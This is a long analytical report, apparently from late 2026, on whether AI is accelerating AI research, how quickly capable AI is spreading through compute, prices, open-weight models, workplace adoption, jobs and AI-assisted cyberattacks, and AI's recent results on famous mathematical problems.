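| METR's main analysis | 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4-fold |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | about twofold, but 1.3-fold or threefold would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the speed-up look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

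The unreleased models make a lasting speed-up more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Including the newer internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is.

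The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic seems likely to have sped up somewhat, but the public evidence alone isn't enough to show that its pace doubled.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. For example, if the pace of progress had risen from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2.

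Factors other than AI's help with research probably mattered more at first. In an April 2026 passage shared by the forum user andsoitis, Anthropic attributed an earlier jump in its models' scores to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from AI. A new kind of model can also speed up progress without doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

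Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for settling on a figure near 80%, so outsiders can check this part of the assessment least.

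### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's work caused the speedup, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

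In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

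On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore shows that the company expects AI to at least double the pace, but it is not separate evidence that AI had already done so.

### Why doubled progress takes far more than double the labour

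Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

First, researchers improve software, but some of AI's progress comes from larger training runs. Suppose that software and compute each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software's contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

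Second, labour is only one of the things that researchers need to improve software. Cotra assumes that research effort F depends equally on compute for experiments, K, and labour, L:

F = K^0.5 × L^0.5

If K stays on its old path, doubling F takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. So doubling overall progress takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much research labour.

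Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, each improvement takes more work, so Cotra guesses that the present boost to labour is about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving every researcher a team of ten would achieve less than this because of crowding.

The same reasoning shows why a single speed-up isn't a self-sustaining loop. Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year before a new tool arrived, the returns parameter r is 1.2, and the crowding exponent λ is 0.6. If the tool doubles the pace of software progress but never improves, Jones's equation implies that the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after one year and 1.2 times after two.

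To keep the doubled pace, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year on top of its previous growth. If all of that has to come from AI's boost to labour, and labour counts for only half of research effort, the boost has to grow about sixfold a year. AI therefore has to keep improving as a researcher just to hold progress at twice its old speed, and has to improve faster than that for progress to accelerate further.

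METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the average pace in two periods. It can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second period, which is what we would most like to know about a feedback loop.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. Her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls it "naive".

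It assumes that METR is right about the speed-up and its cause, and that each gain in capability keeps giving researchers a large boost. It also assumes that harder ideas, scarce compute and slow training runs don't offset the gains. How quickly progress compounds depends heavily on how much AI has to improve before the pace of progress doubles again.

The table shows three hypothetical scenarios, all starting at twice the old pace. A "year's worth" means a year of progress at the old pace.

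| Progress needed before the pace doubles again | First four doublings of the pace | Result if the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| One year's worth each time | 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | Infinite within 12 months |
| Two years' worth each time | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Infinite within 24 months |
| One year's worth, then two, four and eight | 6 months each | Doubles every 6 months but never infinite |

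Minimum generation times would stop a real process from following either of the first two patterns to the end. But even under the third, progress after two years would be 16 times as fast as the new pace. We can't tell from a single comparison between two periods which of these patterns, if any, AI is following.

### What the findings imply for an explosion

Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. If the report is right, AI is already closer to automating AI research than he had thought, and is approaching that point faster.

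For the second conclusion, he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

higher capability → more research labour → more research effort → higher capability

The first stage looks much stronger than he had expected. AI seems to have increased research labour a great deal, while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected that increase to require considerably more progress.

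He only slightly changes his view of the second stage, where a shortage of compute could prevent extra labour from producing much extra research. The pace of progress appears to have doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that more labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But this doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace. In the weak-link formula for research, an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute means that extra labour can at most double research effort. Cotra's estimate that software progress is two to three times as fast would reach or exceed that limit, but it would be consistent with an elasticity of 0.7, where the limit is fivefold.

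Davidson also warns that many algorithmic improvements may bring large gains only in bigger training runs. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The third stage looks a bit stronger than before, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from AI being easier to improve than expected. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour still has to explain the faster progress. Unless hiring or the growth in compute for experiments sped up significantly, research must have become more productive, which would also strengthen the loop.

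Davidson sensibly concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". The evidence weakens Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But all of it comes from a period when people still did a large part of the research, so it can't show what will happen to the returns once AI does it all.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

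In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

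The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people.

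The two statements could both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu had seen more results by the time he spoke. As Naam's argument implies, AI can also do much of the research without pushing progress above the old trend. And a faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster improvement, since the four models balanced speed and depth differently.

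There are good reasons to think Anthropic and Google really do differ. According to Albergotti's *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (2026), Google's best models were six months behind the leaders in coding ability in August 2026. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who said Google had not prioritized coding agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. If the first big gains come from AI that programs experiments, a company with weaker coding models should see less of a speed-up.

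Each company also uses its own index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic can fall as low as 1.1 under other assumptions. A modest speed-up at both companies could therefore look like steady progress on one index and a doubling on the other. The two explanations are hard to separate unless an outside evaluator can apply the same index to both companies' unreleased models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These would make companies easier to compare, but the first doesn't measure speed. At DeepMind, for example, AI wrote most of the production code while progress continued at its usual pace.

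### Why more code is weak evidence

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful and concise as before, all the standard economic models in Kwa (2026) imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

For example, suppose that coding and other work each count for half of research, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding counts for only a third, output doubles. So even taken at face value, an eightfold increase in code implies a much smaller increase in research output.

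The assumption about quality may be wrong, though. AI may write longer programs, and people may use it to test ideas they would once have dismissed. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis, one reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, coding that took no time could at most double the amount of useful code, so at least three-quarters of the eightfold output would not be useful.

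Estimates by staff have other problems. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's guess of 10 times, but employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Writing about its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

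### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Choosing better experiments helps relieve a shortage of compute because researchers learn more from each one, whereas writing code faster helps little. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose better experiments. This ability is one part of "research taste", which also includes choosing interesting problems.

The test has eight open-ended tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. The AI model being tested receives a problem, designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the programs, so a model can't do better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

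Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared 20 AI models with the best expert attempt. A model counted as twice as efficient if it reached the expert's score with half the compute. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small.

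The best models were reaching good results with less and less compute. Their efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued and carried over to real research, AI could get much more out of a fixed supply of chips. However, the models' final scores were improving no faster than before, and the doubling time by that measure was still 14.6 months.

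TasteVal also gives the models their research problems, and other tests suggest that AI is weaker at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same is true of AI research, people will still have to choose its direction for now, even when AI plans and runs most of the experiments.

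## How fast capable AI is spreading

Testing whether a proliferative explosion has begun requires data on how many copies of capable AI models the world's chips can run, how much a given level of ability costs, who has access to the models, and how much work people delegate to them.

### How many copies the chips can run

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year. Because chips take months to install, perhaps only 12 to 16 million H100s' worth was running.

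The supply of AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI warns that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. The 2.5-fold rate matches the one Forethought used for inference compute when it calculated the AI population.

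This growth comes from more spending and better chips. Capital spending by the big cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance than the year before (Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66%). Together, these increases make the amount of computing power sold each year about 2.5 times the previous year's (1.7 × 1.49). If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would still increase that amount by about half each year.

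Spending on AI is still rising fast. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned 2026 spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expects all AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5%, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years. The trend can't last much longer than that unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

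The number of copies these chips could run depends heavily on the kind of work they do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The last column converts the estimate into a number of copies by dividing it by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

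| Text the model reads for each request | Tokens written per second | Copies working at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The model has to process all the text in its context each time it writes a token, so long tasks need much more computing capacity. The same chips that could hold hundreds of millions of short conversations could run only about 14 million agents that each keep a large software project in context, which is closer to what a skilled job requires.

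Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing roughly tenfold. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by about 30% in early 2026. The gap between supply and demand may since have narrowed a little for long tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

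It is less clear whether AI is paying for its own expansion. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Total revenue can look super-exponential even if no company's growth is accelerating. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. For example, if one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

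Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at the companies that buy most of the chips (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Although the number of AI copies is growing, ownership of the machines that run them is becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

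### What a given ability costs

The price of AI falls much faster when we compare models of equal performance than when we compare models in the same price class. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (36% a year). But the models in each class also get better. For a fixed level of performance, Epoch AI finds that the price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test.

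The range is too wide to be of much use for forecasting, though even its low end is an extremely fast fall. Better chips can explain only a small part of the fall, so most of it must come from better software, smaller models and competition between sellers.

Meta's models are a current example. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page from an independent company that tests AI models, lists a score of 44 for the top version of Muse Wonder and 36 for the top version of the smaller Muse Ember. Ember takes 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 18 for Wonder. In November 2026 the same company put Ember's cost per task at about a fiftieth of Wonder's, so anyone whose work needs only a score of 36 can get about fifty tasks done for the price of one on Wonder.

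Muse Spark 1.3, an older Meta model, scores 37, just above Ember. Its tokens cost $0.78 per million, while Ember's cost $0.07, according to Artificial Analysis. The price of nearly the same ability therefore fell to about one-eleventh in the roughly two months between the models' introductions. These prices come from only one company, and Meta may be selling Ember at a loss to attract customers.

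The most capable AI isn't getting cheaper in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the same index, far above any Meta model, and the hardest tasks often need a model to think for a long time, which is expensive. Epoch AI argues that this expense is temporary for any particular task, because the cost of reaching a given ability soon drops. The best AI at any moment can therefore remain scarce even as cheaper AI spreads very widely.

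### How far open-weight models trail

To measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, researchers usually take a new open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases.

| Date of estimate | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
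| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The August figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The figures don't show that the lag is growing, because the later ones cover narrower abilities.

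Even for general ability, the estimated lag depends on the method. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the best closed models were improving by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. Individual models can also differ from the average. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 when it came out in April 2026, and Epoch AI's data show that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier.

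Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026, the best of them in Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, and that Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. These scores can't be converted into months, so it's too early to say how far behind Ergo is.

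A lag of four to seven months is short for such an expensive technology, and it means that a developer can't keep an ability to itself for long after selling access to it. But the comparison covers only released models. If a company first uses a new model internally for three months, outsiders wait three months longer than the measured lag.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent access from a company with suitable chips. Renting is not always cheaper than using a closed model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of a task at $0.68 with GLM-5.3 and $0.58 to $0.63 with two closed models that scored one point lower.

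### Why surveys of use disagree

American surveys from late 2025 and 2026 put AI adoption anywhere from 18% to 78%. They mostly differ because they count different things.

From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses surveyed said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). About 20,000 businesses answer each survey, which asks whether the business has used AI "in any of its business functions". Before November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". The wider question more than doubled the figure for manufacturers, so we can't compare recent answers with older ones.

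In November 2025, 41% of employed respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 adults at a time, said they used generative AI for their job. That month, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which surveys executives, found that 78% of employees worked at firms that used some form of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares these surveys with a third and attributes most of the gap in their results to firm size. Large firms use AI the most, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers.

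An imaginary town shows how all of these numbers can be right. It has 99 shops with five workers each and a hospital with 2,000. Only the hospital uses AI, and half its staff use it for six hours of a 40-hour week. Then 1% of the town's employers use AI, 80% of workers have an employer that uses it, 40% of workers use it themselves, and AI helps with 6% of working hours.

The American figures for working time are similar to the town's. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. The share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours workers said it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. If users work average hours, the average user spends about six hours a week with AI and saves a little over two.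 These figures are rough because people choose from broad ranges, such as "1 to 4 hours" a day, and the survey uses the midpoint.

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers told Gallup they used AI in their jobs, but only 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees found only limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how organisations get work done.

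Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. People with almost the same job often differed in how they used AI, which suggests that habits and workplace rules matter as well as what AI can do. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption would predict.

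But surveys of people can miss most of the work that AI does. If the hospital in the example set a thousand agents to check bills every night, its AI would do far more work, yet none of the four percentages would change. A few users may also account for much of the work. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Worldwide use is estimated at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, so these employees, about one in 100,000 people, would account for nearly half a percent of it. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

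Token counts have the opposite fault because they include wasted work. The amount of useful work that people delegate to AI is probably growing faster than surveys suggest and more slowly than token counts.

### Missing jobs

If AI copies were replacing many people, employment data should eventually show it. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off. The report named AI as a possible cause.

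Generative AI could account for the 1.5 million missing jobs if employers responded to the time it saves by hiring less. Saving 2.2% of the work of roughly 160 million Americans would equal the work of about 3.5 million full-time workers. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do little office work unaided. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom are plausible causes of the early part. The estimate of 1.5 million is also correct only if the old trend would have continued without AI.

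Call centres should be a clearer case, because chatbots can do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but some of those jobs may have moved abroad. Call centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's count, reported by The Straits Times in November 2026. Even if AI caused the whole global decline, it would have removed only about 2% of the jobs each year.

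### The rise in cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said that these were familiar kinds of attack carried out faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

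Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or about eight times as many per day. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) links many of them to AI, but it is unclear from the count how many would have happened anyway, and one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports.

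Ordinary people may not have noticed the start of the rise. In June and September, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase, though the second poll came before October's surge in Japan.

These attacks are probably the best recent example of what a proliferative explosion could look like. They needed AI that was cheap and easy to get, but no new ability. Attackers also don't have to wait for a cautious employer to approve a tool or reorganise an office, and they lose very little when an attempt fails. AI can spread in weeks where those conditions hold, but they don't hold for most legitimate work.

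### Which measures are exploding

Converting the main figures to yearly rates shows how far apart they are.

| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed level of ability | falls 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Tokens used worldwide | about 10-fold rise |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold rise |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5-fold rise |
| Work hours in which Americans use generative AI | about 1.3-fold rise |
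| American workers who use it each week | about 1.2-fold rise |
| Jobs in call centres worldwide | about 2% fall |

The first four are growing very fast, so they are explosive in a loose sense. The percentage growth rate isn't clearly rising for any of them, and for chips it has fallen since 2023. Worker adoption is growing at an ordinary pace for a popular new technology.

The number of users can't grow as much as the number of tokens, though. Since 39% of workers already use generative AI each week, that share can rise at most 2.6-fold, while the amount of work each person delegates has no such limit. If AI begins to multiply through the wider economy, the first signs will probably be people delegating more hours and tasks, and businesses producing more without hiring.

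## Whether science and technology are advancing faster

If AI is starting to speed up science, the effect should appear early in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or factories to open. Between May and December 2026, AI played a large part in settling four famous problems: the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem. A technology explosion would need similar progress in many other fields, including those that depend on slow experiments.

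### Four famous problems

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

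In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do. It produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the grid comes from a simple number system, the whole numbers combined with the square root of −1. The model instead used a series of larger and larger number systems, which contain increasingly many numbers of size exactly 1. Each of these numbers acts as a step of length one between points.

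The model relied heavily on existing mathematics, and people had already thought of using such number systems. But most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to search hard for a counterexample. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In one version, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so the extra term doubles the number of pairs only once the number of points has roughly 5 × 10^36 digits. The proof settles Erdős's question but has no obvious practical use.

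The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000, which is well below √x, a million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months towards the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He guided Claude to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but he published no readable version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

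Checking the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the hypothesis is correctly stated in Lean, that the files compile and prove exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Within five days, Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) wrote with the help of AI, still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

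The other two results are much shorter. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial formula with several inputs and outputs passes a simple test, another polynomial formula can reverse it. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check it by running the test and finding two inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, July 2026).

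The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. In December, Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that constructs a transformation with no such part.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that OpenAI published a result on an easier version of the invariant subspace problem in October. Claude read a construction taken from that result on 5 November and had its own proof by 14 November. One company's AI therefore built on the work of another's within weeks, and progress could start to compound in this way.

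According to the blog, two mathematicians announced the opposite answer in 2013 but withdrew it after others found a gap within days. A Lean check rules out gaps of that kind, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that they match and ran the proof through three checkers.

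### From striking examples to a success rate

These results show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose how many problems their models failed to solve. They also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

Even the number of advances can be unclear. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts 372, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, by the journalist Kai Williams (2026), counts 706 significant results. Credit can be just as hard to assign. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos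 españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected its Navier–Stokes announcement to acknowledge work by Spanish researchers.

To measure how often AI models could solve open mathematical conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 from Erdős's problems before testing any model on them. Each was important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

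Two successes out of 68 is a rate of 3%, though with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 10%. The cost was about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five solutions and the total cost to over $220,000. The last three therefore cost roughly $67,000 each, including some money spent solving the same problems again. The test also required models to write proofs in Lean, so a model could fail because it couldn't formalise a correct argument.

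AI does much better on smaller research problems. First Proof (2026) tests AI on problems that mathematicians have recently solved, and expert reviewers grade the answers. In October, each system had 24 hours to solve ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long.

| System | Previous batch | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which makes repeated use of OpenAI's model | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
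| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |

The cost per correct answer fell from $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model on its own, and by about half for ProofCouncil. But each batch contains new problems, so October's batch may have been easier. The one system built on an open-weight model solved none of the problems.

The success rate on a fixed list also differs from the pace of a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observes that, as of August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems. Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, points out that AI solved many obscure ones with small changes to familiar methods. He nevertheless considers three of its solutions, including the one to the unit distance problem, a watershed.

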